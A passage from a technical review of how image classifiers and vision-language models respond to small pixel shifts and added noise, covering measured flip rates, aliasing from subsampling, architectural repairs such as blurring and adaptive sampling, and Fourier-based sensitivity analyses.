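Shifman and Weiss tested one-pixel crop shifts on newer networks, using pictures resized to 256 × 256 pixels. DINOv2 had an accuracy of 84.1% in this test. Its label stayed the same in 97.6% of cases under a random one-pixel shift, and for 93.5% of pictures under the worst one-pixel shift.

DINOv2 was steadier than ResNet-50 (94.5% and 86.5%), but size and training data do not fully explain the differences between models. ConvNeXt-L, a large modern convolutional network, did slightly better than DINOv2, at 97.9% and 94.4%. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned pictures, did no better than ResNet-50, at 94.4% and 85.4%. The comparison with OpenCLIP is loose because the researchers measured its accuracy with a nearest-neighbour method instead of a linear probe.

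Most of the label changes occur with a shift of just one pixel. When the shift grew from one pixel to nine, DINOv2's consistency fell from 97.6% to 95.9%, and ResNet-50's from 94.5% to 91.6%. DINOv2's worst-case stability fell further, from 93.5% to 84.2%.

Shifman and Weiss also tested the features, which are the numbers a network computes before its final layer turns them into a label. They used these numbers to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, then shifted the original picture by one pixel and searched again. With DINOv2, a random shift changed the search result in 15.2% of cases, and the worst shift changed it for 37.6% of pictures. With OpenCLIP, the worst shift changed it for 43%.

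These results are the source of the widely quoted claim that a one-pixel shift affects about 40% of pictures even in the best models. That figure refers to changes in the models' internal representations, not in the labels they assign. In the same worst-case test, DINOv2's label changed for only about 6.5% of pictures.

The two numbers are compatible because the neighbour test is much stricter. The label stays "golf ball" as long as the features remain in the region that the final layer assigns to golf balls, whereas the nearest neighbour stays the same only if the features remain closest to one particular golf-ball picture. Several of the 1,300 pictures may be almost equally close, and a tiny movement can then change which is nearest, so a changed neighbour does not show that the features moved far. A changed neighbour matters more for applications that compare features directly, such as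 image search, than for classification.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested how cyclic shifts affect XCiT, a vision transformer with convolutional layers. After a random shift by whole pixels, the smallest version gave the same label to 83.7% of ImageNet pictures, and a larger version to 91.4%. The researchers then tried all 169 shifts of up to six pixels in each direction and scored each picture on its worst shift. Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9% for the smallest version and from 82.0% to 70.9% for the larger one. Versions they redesigned to reduce aliasing kept more than 99% of labels under random shifts.

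They also compared several transformers under crop shifts, and the plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy. But under shifts of a fraction of a pixel, it did better than XCiT and two other transformers with more built-in image structure. In a plain vision transformer, a shift changes which pixels share a patch. The position of the patch grid also affects models that label every pixel. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, averaged the outputs for four grid positions and gained about 0.8 to 1.4 points on a standard measure of overlap between the predicted and correct regions.

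### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures are similarly unstable. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* gives the example of a model asked whether a picture of butterflies contains two monarchs. A cyclic shift of two pixels to the left, barely visible to a person, changed the model's answer from "yes" to "no".

*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* used horizontal cyclic shifts of 4 to 16 pixels, left or right, for its main measurements. On 560 pictures, 8% of the shifts changed GPT-4o's answer, and 19% of the pictures had at least one changed answer. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 7% and 17%. Both models are several generations old. For five smaller open models tested on a larger set, at least one shift changed the answer for 11% to 24% of the pictures, depending on the model.

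In the same paper, models were also far more likely to be right about questions they answered consistently. The stability of small open models helped predict whether larger closed models would answer correctly. Part of the instability therefore seems to come from the difficulty of the question, not only from the design of a particular model.

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) applied the same range of shifts to newer open models. They asked multiple-choice questions and took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, which avoids random variation in written answers. For Qwen3-VL-2B, at least one of eight shifts changed the answer for 16.8% of pictures, but a single shift did so in only 6.2% of cases. When they added a border or cropped the edges by 4 to 16 pixels, the corresponding figures were 16.9% and 6.5%.

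The changes were concentrated in a minority of pictures. Most pictures kept the same answer under all eight shifts, while the other 16.8% changed under about three of them on average. If each shift had an independent 6.2% chance of changing the answer, about 40% of pictures would have changed at least once.

Accuracy barely reflects these changes. In 27,944 tests of shifted pictures, Wani and colleagues counted 694 answers that went from right to wrong and 618 that went from wrong to right, a net loss of only 0.3 percentage points.

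Larger models were not consistently more stable. At least one shift changed the answer of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model for 22.9% of pictures and that of the 12-billion-parameter model for 35.5%, although the larger model was more accurate on unchanged pictures. Comparisons between model families are less certain because each family resizes pictures differently, so a 16-pixel shift may be a different fraction of the resized picture.

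A shift could alter the correct answer to a question about position, for example if an object at the left edge reappears at the right. As a check, Wani and colleagues blurred 100 pictures from another dataset. Blurring cannot move any object, yet 8.0% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers changed, so instability on this scale does not require objects to change position.

The researchers also measured how far a shift moved the model's internal representation of a picture. On average, it moved about 4% of the typical distance between the representations of two unrelated pictures. In this model at least, a shift usually changes the representation only slightly, but some pictures are close enough to a boundary between answers that a slight change is enough to change the answer.

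*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested a related ability in more recent models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by asking them whether one picture was a rotated copy of another. With extra guidance in the prompt, GPT-5.2's score on characters from the Malayalam script rose from 34% to 85%. These scores are not flip rates, because the task requires a model to recognise a transformation explicitly, and a model could fail at that and still label both pictures correctly.

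### Comparing the results

| Model | Type of shift | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, two versions | One-pixel crop shift | Flip rate | 6.1% and 14% |
| ResNet-50, two versions | One pixel within a black border | Flip rate | 20% and 29% |
| ResNet-50 | Worst of 25 shifts, up to 24 pixels | Accuracy before and after | 76.0% → 60.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Worst video frame within 0.3 seconds | Accuracy before and after | 67.5% → 52.5% |
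| DINOv2 | Random one-pixel crop shift | Same label | 97.6% |
| DINOv2 | Worst one-pixel crop shift | Same label | 93.5% |
| DINOv2 | Worst one-pixel crop shift | Same nearest neighbour | 62.4% |
| XCiT-Small | Random cyclic shift | Same label | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Eight cyclic shifts, 4 to 16 pixels | Pictures with at least one changed answer | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | Cyclic shifts, 4 to 16 pixels | Pictures with at least one changed answer | 19% |

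The rows cannot be ranked against each other because they do not all use the same type of shift. For example, the table does not establish that XCiT-Small is less stable than DINOv2, since one was tested with cyclic shifts and the other with one-pixel crop shifts. The type of shift can even change the order of the models, as it does for the plain vision transformer in Michaeli and Soudry's comparison.

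The measured rate also depends on how many shifts are tested. The 16.8% for Qwen3-VL-2B is the share of pictures for which at least one of eight shifts changes the answer, so it is not comparable with a flip rate for single shifts. The model's single-shift rate is 6.2%, close to the 6.1% for one version of ResNet-50. This similarity means little, though, because Qwen3-VL-2B was choosing among a few answers to a question and ResNet-50 among 1,000 classes.

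The list of possible labels can by itself have a large effect on how often a shift changes the answer. Michaeli and Soudry adapted XCiT-Small to two sets of small photographs. The network kept its label on 98.4% of shifted pictures in the set with ten classes and on 87.4% in the set with a hundred. With more classes, a picture is more likely to be close to a boundary between two of them.

Comparisons are safest within one experiment that gives every model the same pictures, shifts and labels. In such experiments, newer networks often label shifted pictures more consistently than older ones, but the results for OpenCLIP and the larger Gemma model show that neither more training data nor greater size guarantees consistency.

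### Why a shift does not identify the feature

These tests show a failure of invariance, meaning that the classifier's answer depends on the picture's exact position on the pixel grid when it should not. Because a shift moves the object and its surroundings together, the tests do not identify which feature the classifier used.

Azulay and Weiss attribute the instability to aliasing inside the network and to training pictures that cover too narrow a range of positions and sizes. Either problem could affect a network's response to an animal's ear as easily as its response to the riverbank, so these explanations also do not show whether the network relies on the animal or the background.

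A stable label does not show that a network recognises the object either. Azulay and Weiss mention a classifier that uses only a picture's power spectrum, which records how strongly the picture contains stripes of each width and direction but not where they are. A cyclic shift does not change the power spectrum, so this classifier would have a flip rate of zero, but it could still label a picture "otter" because of the ripples on the water.

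## Why small shifts change the answer

Shifting a picture slightly often changes the label a convolutional network gives it, even though the network's filters respond to an otter's ear in the same way wherever the ear appears. Azulay and Weiss give two reasons. The network discards values at fixed positions on the pixel grid as it shrinks its feature maps, and it learns to compensate only for pictures that resemble the training set. Other researchers have built networks that don't depend on the grid. Comparing these with ordinary networks indicates how much of the sensitivity comes from discarding values this way, and whether removing that sensitivity reduces accuracy.

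### Subsampling and the sampling theorem

If every layer applied its filters at every position, moving the picture one pixel to the right would move each feature map one position to the right, apart from effects at the border. Many networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each map with its mean. The mean doesn't depend on where the values are, so the label in these networks would stay the same.

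Real networks subsample to save computation. A layer with a stride of two keeps every second value in each direction, so a one-pixel shift changes which values it keeps. Zhang illustrates this with the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling with a stride of two takes the larger value of each successive pair, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one position, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, and the sum doubles from 2 to 4.

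When a layer's input shifts by a multiple of the stride, the layer keeps the same values. But strides multiply from layer to layer. InceptionResNetV2 has a total subsampling factor of 60, so only about one in 3,600 shifts preserves the sampled values exactly. Azulay and Weiss also trained separate classifiers on the features of successive layers. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of labels for classifiers trained on early layers, and the share grew with depth.

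Subsampling does not have to cause this. According to the sampling theorem, evenly spaced samples determine a signal completely if there are more than two per cycle of its fastest oscillation. With a stride of two, every cycle in the feature map must therefore be longer than four positions. Finer detail produces a false coarse pattern in the samples. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels seem to turn backwards in films.

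Azulay and Weiss prove that global pooling is unaffected by shifts when the theorem's condition holds. Let $r(x)$ be a filter's response at position $x$, and let $x_i$ be the positions that the layer keeps. If the samples determine the whole map, one can interpolate every value from them with some fixed function $B$:

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i).$$

Adding up all positions gives

$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i) \sum_x B(x - x_i) = K \sum_i r(x_i).$$

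The inner sum $K$ is the same for every sample. A shift doesn't change the total on the left, so it doesn't change the total of the samples either, even though the individual samples change.

A filter that responds only when an ear is exactly in the centre of its window violates the condition. With a stride of two, the network detects an ear on an even pixel but misses one on an odd pixel. A filter with a broader response produces some activity in both cases, and if the response is smooth enough, the total activity is the same.

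### Why blurring is only a partial cure

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before sampling it. In Zhang's example, a slight blur after taking the maxima and before subsampling turns the two results into (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), which now both add up to 3.

However, networks subtract a learned threshold from the output of most filters and then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Azulay and Weiss give an example with two copies of a signal that has a single spike, one shifted by one position. They blur each copy with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, keep every second value, subtract a threshold of 5, and apply a ReLU.

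| Step | First copy | Sum | Second copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Blur | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 |
| Every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 |
| ReLU with threshold 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The blur does its job, since both sums are 8 after sampling. But in one copy two neighbouring samples share the spike's weight and neither reaches the threshold, while in the other a single sample carries most of it and does. (The paper's own table ends with 6 instead of 1 because it keeps the value without subtracting the threshold. The sums differ either way.)

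*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) uses a smooth wave to show that stronger blurring would not solve the problem. The wave is a cosine that repeats every 16 positions, so it has no fine detail for blurring to remove. Sampling it at every second position, before and after a one-position shift, gives two sets of eight values that both add up to zero. After a ReLU sets the negative values to zero, the sums are 2.41 and 2.61. They differ because the two sets of samples fall on different points of the wave, so their positive values add up to different totals.

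### Invariance that covers only familiar pictures

Networks for ImageNet usually train on random crops, so each photograph appears in many positions. In principle they could learn filters smooth enough to avoid aliasing, but the training objective rewards only correct answers on the training pictures. To test whether training would favour stability, Zhang made the blur filters of a CIFAR-10 network trainable. Accuracy held, but consistency fell from 98.4% with a fixed five-value filter to 97.3% with a trainable one.

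Training pictures show objects in a narrow range of positions and sizes because photographers centre their subjects and fill the frame with them. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers by hand and found that almost every picture was a centred close-up of the face. A network can classify all of these correctly, at every crop position used in training, without learning to recognise a small terrier in the corner of a picture.

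To test this explanation, they varied the size of the photograph inside a larger frame. When the photograph nearly filled the frame, a one-pixel change altered only about 10% of the labels, compared with about 30% for the more modern networks when it was about 100 pixels wide.

Azulay and Weiss also ran a test without shrinking the images or adding borders, measuring the training similarity of 1,000 ordinary centre crops. The flip rate was close to zero for the crops with the highest training similarity and approached 30% for those with the lowest. Three different networks showed nearly the same pattern. A close-up of a dog's face had high training similarity, while a dog photographed from a distance among other objects had low similarity.

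Chaman and Dokmanić compared learned stability with stability built into the architecture. They trained several versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested them on upside-down pictures, which were not in the training data. Consistency fell from 97.8% to 84.9% for the version trained on shifted pictures, and from 98.2% to 89.2% for a version with blurring. It stayed at 100% for a version designed to be unaffected by cyclic shifts, although that version's accuracy dropped from 94.0% to 44.8%. Subsampling therefore lets a shift alter the features, and training suppresses this effect mainly for the kinds of pictures it covered.

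The same conclusion follows from a small CIFAR-10 network that Azulay and Weiss built without subsampling. It was about as accurate as a version with subsampling, at roughly 80%, and shifts never changed its answers, even for picture sizes not used in training. An unfamiliar picture alone is therefore not enough to make a shift change the answer if the architecture prevents the shift from affecting the output.

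### Patches and position codes

Vision transformers have few subsampling layers, but they begin with a drastic one. Cutting a picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turning each into a vector is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16. A one-pixel shift slightly changes the content of every patch, whereas a shift of exactly 16 pixels only moves the patches to new places in the grid, except at the edge, where some patches change. Shifman and Weiss observed the effect of this grid in DINOv2, whose probability for the correct class rose and fell rhythmically as they moved the crop sideways.

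Even a shift by a whole patch can change the output, because position codes mark each patch's place in the grid. A patch showing an ear therefore enters the network as a different vector if it moves from the third column to the fourth. The codes are needed because self-attention alone treats the patches as an unordered set. Some models instead use relative codes, which depend only on the distance between two patches. These handle shifts by whole patches but not one-pixel shifts, which change the patches' contents.

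Position codes can also help a transformer classify images correctly. Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, estimated how much a transformer's output depends on its position codes by shuffling them among the patches. They then trained networks with and without the codes. Removing the codes greatly reduced accuracy on photographs of house numbers, where the task is to name the middle digit. On satellite pictures, where a river or motorway can appear anywhere, networks without the codes were more accurate. Results for ordinary photo collections, including CIFAR-10 and a ten-class part of ImageNet, fell in between. Photographers tend to centre the subject in these collections, so a transformer can use position to decide which of several objects to name.

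How much the position codes contribute to shift sensitivity depends on the rest of the model. Michaeli and Soudry removed them from the smallest XCiT, which also has convolutional layers, and accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 70.7%. *What DINO saw* (2026) replaced DINOv2's position codes with a scheme based on relative distance, then trained a single layer on top of each model to label every region of a picture. A cyclic shift barely affected either model. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the correct regions, the original DINOv2 went from 0.762 to 0.760, and the modified one stayed at 0.769. The added layer had apparently learned to ignore most of the position information.

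### Repairs inside the network

Zhang's repair inserts a fixed blur before each subsampling step and changes nothing else. With the blur, ResNet-50 gave two random crops of the same photograph matching labels 91.3% of the time, up from 89.2%, which removed only about a fifth of the disagreements. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%. Doubling the number of layers raised the rate of matching labels by only 0.6 points. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on shrunken photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the labels. With ordinary crops, the share of labels that changed was again near zero for familiar pictures but reached about 20% for unfamiliar ones. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) refines the method with a small module that sets a different blur for each part of the picture.

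Chaman and Dokmanić used another method, called adaptive polyphase sampling. A stride of two can keep any of four grids of values, depending on whether it starts at an even or odd row and column. Ordinary networks always keep the same one, but with this method the network keeps the grid with the largest overall magnitude. Apart from moving values within the grids, a cyclic shift only changes which grid holds which values, so the network selects the same values before and after the shift. Any ReLU that follows receives the same inputs, apart from their position, and global pooling removes the difference in position.

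With this rule, a ResNet-18's consistency on ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 100% under cyclic shifts of up to 32 pixels, and its accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. Accuracy probably rose because none of these networks had trained on shifted pictures. When Chaman and Dokmanić included random shifts in training on CIFAR-10, the ordinary and modified networks were about equally accurate.

With adaptive sampling, detail too fine for the chosen grid still creates false patterns (aliasing), but these patterns stay the same after every whole-pixel shift. Much of the instability that researchers attribute to aliasing is therefore due, more precisely, to always sampling on a fixed grid.

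Adaptive sampling is less reliable than alias-free design for half-pixel shifts. These shifts produce values that were on none of the original grids, so adaptive sampling can no longer select the same samples. When Michaeli and Soudry applied it to XCiT-Small, consistency was 100% for whole-pixel shifts but 94.0% for half-pixel shifts. Their Alias-Free ViT reached 99.5% and 99.4%, while the unmodified network had 91.4% and 89.8%. Accuracy was 82.0% for the unmodified network, 81.8% for the alias-free version and 81.3% with adaptive sampling.

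The alias-free version changes nearly every part of the transformer. It replaces the single large step of cutting patches with a series of convolutions, and filters out fine detail before each reduction in size. It applies each nonlinear function on a finer grid and filters the result before returning to the coarser one. It has no position codes. For attention, it keeps XCiT's method, which compares channels (the separate numbers in each patch's vector) instead of comparing patches. The weight that connects channels $i$ and $j$ depends on

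$$\sum_n K_{ni}\, Q_{nj},$$

where $n$ runs over all patches and $K$ and $Q$ are two learned transformations of the patch vectors. When the content moves to other patches, the sum has the same terms in a different order, so the weights do not change. All this filtering is slow. Training took 487 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 69 hours for the ordinary XCiT-Small.

Besides subsampling, sensitivity to position can come from giving each position in the last feature map separate weights, as the older network VGG-16 does. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) replaced the layers containing these weights with global average pooling and tested the result on 160 ImageNet classes with cyclic shifts of up to 50 pixels. The average loss in accuracy relative to the centred picture fell from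 0.09 to 0.06, and mean accuracy over all shifts rose from 64% to 66%. A version that pooled the maps at several depths reduced the loss to 0.05.

Some error remained, which Alabau-Bosque and colleagues traced to subsampling in tests on handwritten digits. With pooling windows two pixels wide, accuracy fell at odd shifts and recovered at even ones. With windows of three or four pixels, the pattern repeated every three or four pixels, respectively. Global pooling therefore removes a network's dependence on an object's general location but cannot restore values that an earlier layer discarded.

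### Camera-like shifts and crop selection

The perfect scores above are for cyclic shifts. After a crop shift, the two pictures no longer contain the same pixel values. Padding makes this worse, because convolutional networks usually surround each feature map with zeros, and small differences near the border spread inward from layer to layer. When Chaman and Dokmanić tested CIFAR-10 networks with zero padding and random crops, adaptive sampling raised ResNet-18's consistency from 90.8% to 95.1%, and adding a blur raised it to 96.3%.

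Shifman and Weiss found a similar limit in an alias-free version of ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network. It is completely stable under cyclic shifts, but the worst one-pixel crop shift changed its label for 2.7% of pictures, compared with 10.2% for the ordinary ConvNeXt-T. The nearest neighbour in feature space changed for about 10%. This is also the clearest case in which stability may have reduced accuracy, since the alias-free network scored 74.9% and the ordinary one 78.3%. Because the test used only 1,000 pictures, each figure is uncertain by more than a percentage point.

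Their own fix changes the network's input, not the network itself. A program scores every 140 × 140 pixel crop of a 224 × 224 picture with a fixed formula and passes the highest-scoring crop to the classifier. If the camera turns slightly, that crop is usually still in view and still scores highest, so the classifier receives exactly the same pixels.

The formula doesn't have to find the object, and even multiplying the crop by a fixed pattern of random numbers works. What matters is that the same crop gets the same score wherever it lies. If the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere in a picture of width $n$, and crops have width $k$, the chance that no shift of up to $\Delta$ pixels changes the choice is at least

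$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2 .$$

For $n = 224$, $k = 140$ and a one-pixel shift, this is 91%. For a nine-pixel shift it falls to 42%, because the winning crop is more likely to leave the frame or lose to a crop that has just entered it. Actual stability can be higher, since a good classifier often gives different crops the same label.

When the method used a formula that favours blob-like regions, DINOv2 kept the same label under the worst one-pixel crop shift for 98.8% of pictures, up from 93.5%. The share that kept the same nearest neighbour rose from 62.4% to 95.1%. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%, partly because the smaller crop leaves out some of the picture. When Shifman and Weiss let crops wrap around the edges, stability under whole-pixel cyclic shifts was perfect, and accuracy was 83.9%.

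| Network and repair | Type of shift | Accuracy | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, blur before subsampling | Two random crops | 76.2% → 77.0% | 89.2% → 91.3% |
| ResNet-18, adaptive sampling | Random cyclic shift | 64.9% → 67.1% | 80.4% → 100% |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free version | Random cyclic shift | 82.0% → 81.8% | 91.4% → 99.5% |
| DINOv2, crop selection | Worst one-pixel crop shift | 84.1% → 82.4% | 93.5% → 98.8% |

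### What the repairs imply about features

In these four cases, accuracy rose or fell by about two points at most, while most of the shift sensitivity disappeared in every case except blurring. If the networks had been changing their answers because they relied on a delicate but informative pattern, blocking its effect should have lowered accuracy more. The exact alignment of a picture with the sampling grid therefore seems to carry almost no information about the label. Position codes on house numbers are different, because they provided useful information about position, and removing it lowered accuracy.

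Most of the repaired networks were retrained, so they may have reached the same accuracy with different features. Crop selection, however, left DINOv2's weights unchanged, along with whatever it had learned about golf balls or dogs, and its answers still became much more stable. A changed answer after a one-pixel shift is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores the object.

Stability under shifts is also weak evidence that a classifier recognises the object. Chaman and Dokmanić's networks give an image the same label after any cyclic shift even before training, when their weights are random.

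The link with training similarity is more informative because the architecture and the size of the shift are the same for every picture shown to a given network. They cannot explain why the flip rate is near zero for some pictures and about 30% for others. The difference must come from what the pictures show and how well training covered it. A network that had learned to recognise a terrier by its shape and parts, at any size and position, should not become so much less reliable when the terrier is far away.

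Even so, part of the pattern may have a simpler cause. Classifiers tend to be less confident about unfamiliar pictures, so more of their flips may come from near-ties between classes. Azulay and Weiss found that the average change in probability also rises as pictures become less similar to the training images, but near-ties could explain this too, because the softmax turns the same change in the logits into a larger change in probability near a tie.

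A picture's similarity to the training images also depends on both the object and its surroundings, because it is computed from features of the whole picture. A distant dog among other objects differs from the usual close-up in the dog's size, position and surroundings. Any of these differences could make the label unstable, and separating their effects requires pictures in which only one of them changes.

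## Added noise and spatial frequency

Noise added to a whole picture affects the object and its surroundings alike, as a shift does, but an experimenter can choose how strong the noise is and how coarse its pattern is. Researchers have varied the strength to compare networks with people on equally degraded pictures, and the coarseness to try to find out what level of detail a classifier uses.

### Accuracy as noise grows

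Besides Gaussian noise, experimenters use uniform noise, which adds to each pixel value a random number between $-w$ and $w$, with every value equally likely. Its standard deviation is $w/\sqrt{3}$, so $w = 0.35$ gives a standard deviation of about 0.20 on the 0-to-1 scale. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of the pixels black or white and leaves the others unchanged. Strong Gaussian or uniform noise pushes many pixel values outside the range an image can hold, so experimenters often reduce the image's contrast before adding it.

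As noise gets stronger, a classifier's accuracy falls from its level on clean pictures towards chance, which is 6.25% with 16 classes. Researchers can compare two classifiers by their accuracy at one noise level, their average accuracy over several levels, or the noise level at which their accuracy drops to 50%.

ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built from 15 corruptions at five severities, uses averages. Three of the corruptions are noise: Gaussian noise, as in a photograph taken in poor light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. For each corruption, let $E_s$ be a network's error rate at severity $s$ and $E_0$ its error rate on clean pictures. The benchmark compares these with the error rates $A_s$ and $A_0$ of AlexNet:

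$$\text{corruption error} = \frac{\sum_s E_s}{\sum_s A_s}, \qquad \text{relative corruption error} = \frac{\sum_s (E_s - E_0)}{\sum_s (A_s - A_0)}.$$

The relative version divides a network's drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted pictures by AlexNet's drop. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 scored 76.7% on the ordinary measure and 105.0% on the relative one. It made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted pictures because it was more accurate on clean ones, but corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more. ResNeXt-101, a larger network, had a relative score of 80.1%.

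### People and networks in noise

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three networks of the time on twelve kinds of altered picture. The experiments had 82,880 trials, usually with five or six people per alteration. Each picture appeared for 0.2 seconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain, and the person then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or bottle. The researchers got each network's answer from the same list by adding up its probabilities for the ImageNet classes that matched each category.

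People were much more accurate than the networks under uniform noise. The networks also increasingly favoured a few categories as the pictures got worse. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture "bottle".

The researchers then trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on altered pictures. Each network outperformed people on the alteration it had trained on, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. Training on many alterations did not solve the problem. Two networks trained on every alteration except one type of noise reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the missing type, while a network trained on that type exceeded 70%.

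The accuracy comparisons in these results are now out of date. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models were at least as accurate as people on most of the sets, and the size of the training set mattered most. One network trained on 300 million pictures was much more accurate than people overall.

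The way training images are altered also affects how well a network handles noise. Three networks trained without labels did unusually well on images with uniform noise, although their training included blur and colour distortion but no added noise. Networks trained with labels and the same alterations did just as well, so the improvement came from the alterations.

Equal accuracy does not imply that people and networks use the same evidence. To compare their mistakes, Geirhos and colleagues counted how often a person and a network were both right or both wrong about a picture, then corrected for chance:

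$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}.$$

Two observers who are each right 95% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of pictures even if their mistakes were unrelated, and $\kappa$ would then be zero. More accurate models made more human-like mistakes on five of the 17 sets, including sketches and blurred pictures, but not on the other twelve, which include uniform noise.

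Accuracy in noise has also become harder to interpret because large training sets contain noisy pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found noisy, blurred and compressed pictures in LAION, a collection gathered from the web. A model trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C because its training pictures had similar corruptions. They therefore designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from small unrelated pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines.

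They tested 58 vision models on these distortions. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now several generations old, on a subset. Scores varied far more than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, where they had levelled off. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture instead of 0.2. Large models can therefore do well on distortions that are rare in their training data, and current networks should not be assumed to perform as poorly as the 2018 networks generally did.

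### Spatial frequency

A Fourier transform splits a picture into waves of light and dark stripes, each with its own width, direction, strength and position. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats across the picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the finest stripes repeat 112 times. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, such as the dark bulk of an otter against bright water, while high frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur and small ripples. An octave is a doubling of frequency, such as from 14 to 28 cycles per picture.

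Natural pictures have most of their energy at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Noise therefore overwhelms fine detail first. In a photo of an otter, the outline may still stand out when the noise is much stronger than the pattern of the fur.

Both low and high spatial frequencies can help a network classify pictures. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy was above 30% when only low frequencies remained, which made the pictures look like blobs of colour, and above 50% with high-frequency patterns that people could barely see. Training only for accuracy therefore rewards the use of fine patterns, even though noise easily disrupts them.

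### Adding one wave at a time

A Fourier heat map shows how often a classifier makes mistakes when an experimenter adds a single wave to its input. For each frequency and direction $(i,j)$, Yin and colleagues took a wave $U_{ij}$ with an L2 norm of 1 and added it to each colour channel:

$$\tilde{x} = x + r\,v\,U_{ij},$$

where $v$ sets the strength and $r$ is +1 or −1 at random. They measured the error rate over many pictures and plotted it at position $(i,j)$, with the lowest frequencies in the centre. For ImageNet they used $v = 15.7$, which changes pixel values by about 0.07 on average (in the root-mean-square sense), or 18 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

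An ordinary ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies, and some waves reduced its accuracy below 30%. A network trained on images with Gaussian noise was much more stable at high frequencies but less stable at the lowest ones. Yin and colleagues inferred that noise training makes a network rely more on low frequencies.

They tested this inference by training other networks with a filter in front that removed either high or low frequencies. If noise training works by changing which frequencies a network uses, a filter that removes high frequencies should have similar effects. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, with results on corrupted images averaged over five severities.

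| Pictures | Ordinary training | Noise training | High frequencies removed | Low frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Contrast change | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

Training with noise and removing high frequencies both improved accuracy under noise and blur, and both reduced it under fog and contrast changes, which mainly affect low frequencies. Removing low frequencies had the opposite effects. These results support the explanation, but removing high frequencies raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by only 4 percentage points, compared with 25 for noise training, so discarding fine detail can explain only part of the improvement from noise training.

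Frequency also failed to predict one result on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise whose average strength matched that of fog at every frequency. The network became more stable against added low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Two alterations with the same frequency content can look quite different, because the frequencies do not specify how the waves line up.

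Training can avoid the trade-off between accuracy in noise and accuracy in fog. AutoAugment, which applies a variety of alterations to training images, raised accuracy to 58.0% in Gaussian noise and 65.3% in fog, even after the researchers removed its brightness and contrast changes.

A heat map can also be estimated from a network's gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change to each pixel. The Fourier transform of the gradient gives the effect of a very weak wave at each frequency. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) used this method and found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. Changing these sensitivities during training also improved accuracy on robustness tests. A heat map therefore describes one trained network and does not show which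 frequencies every classifier would need for the task.

### Masking one band at a time

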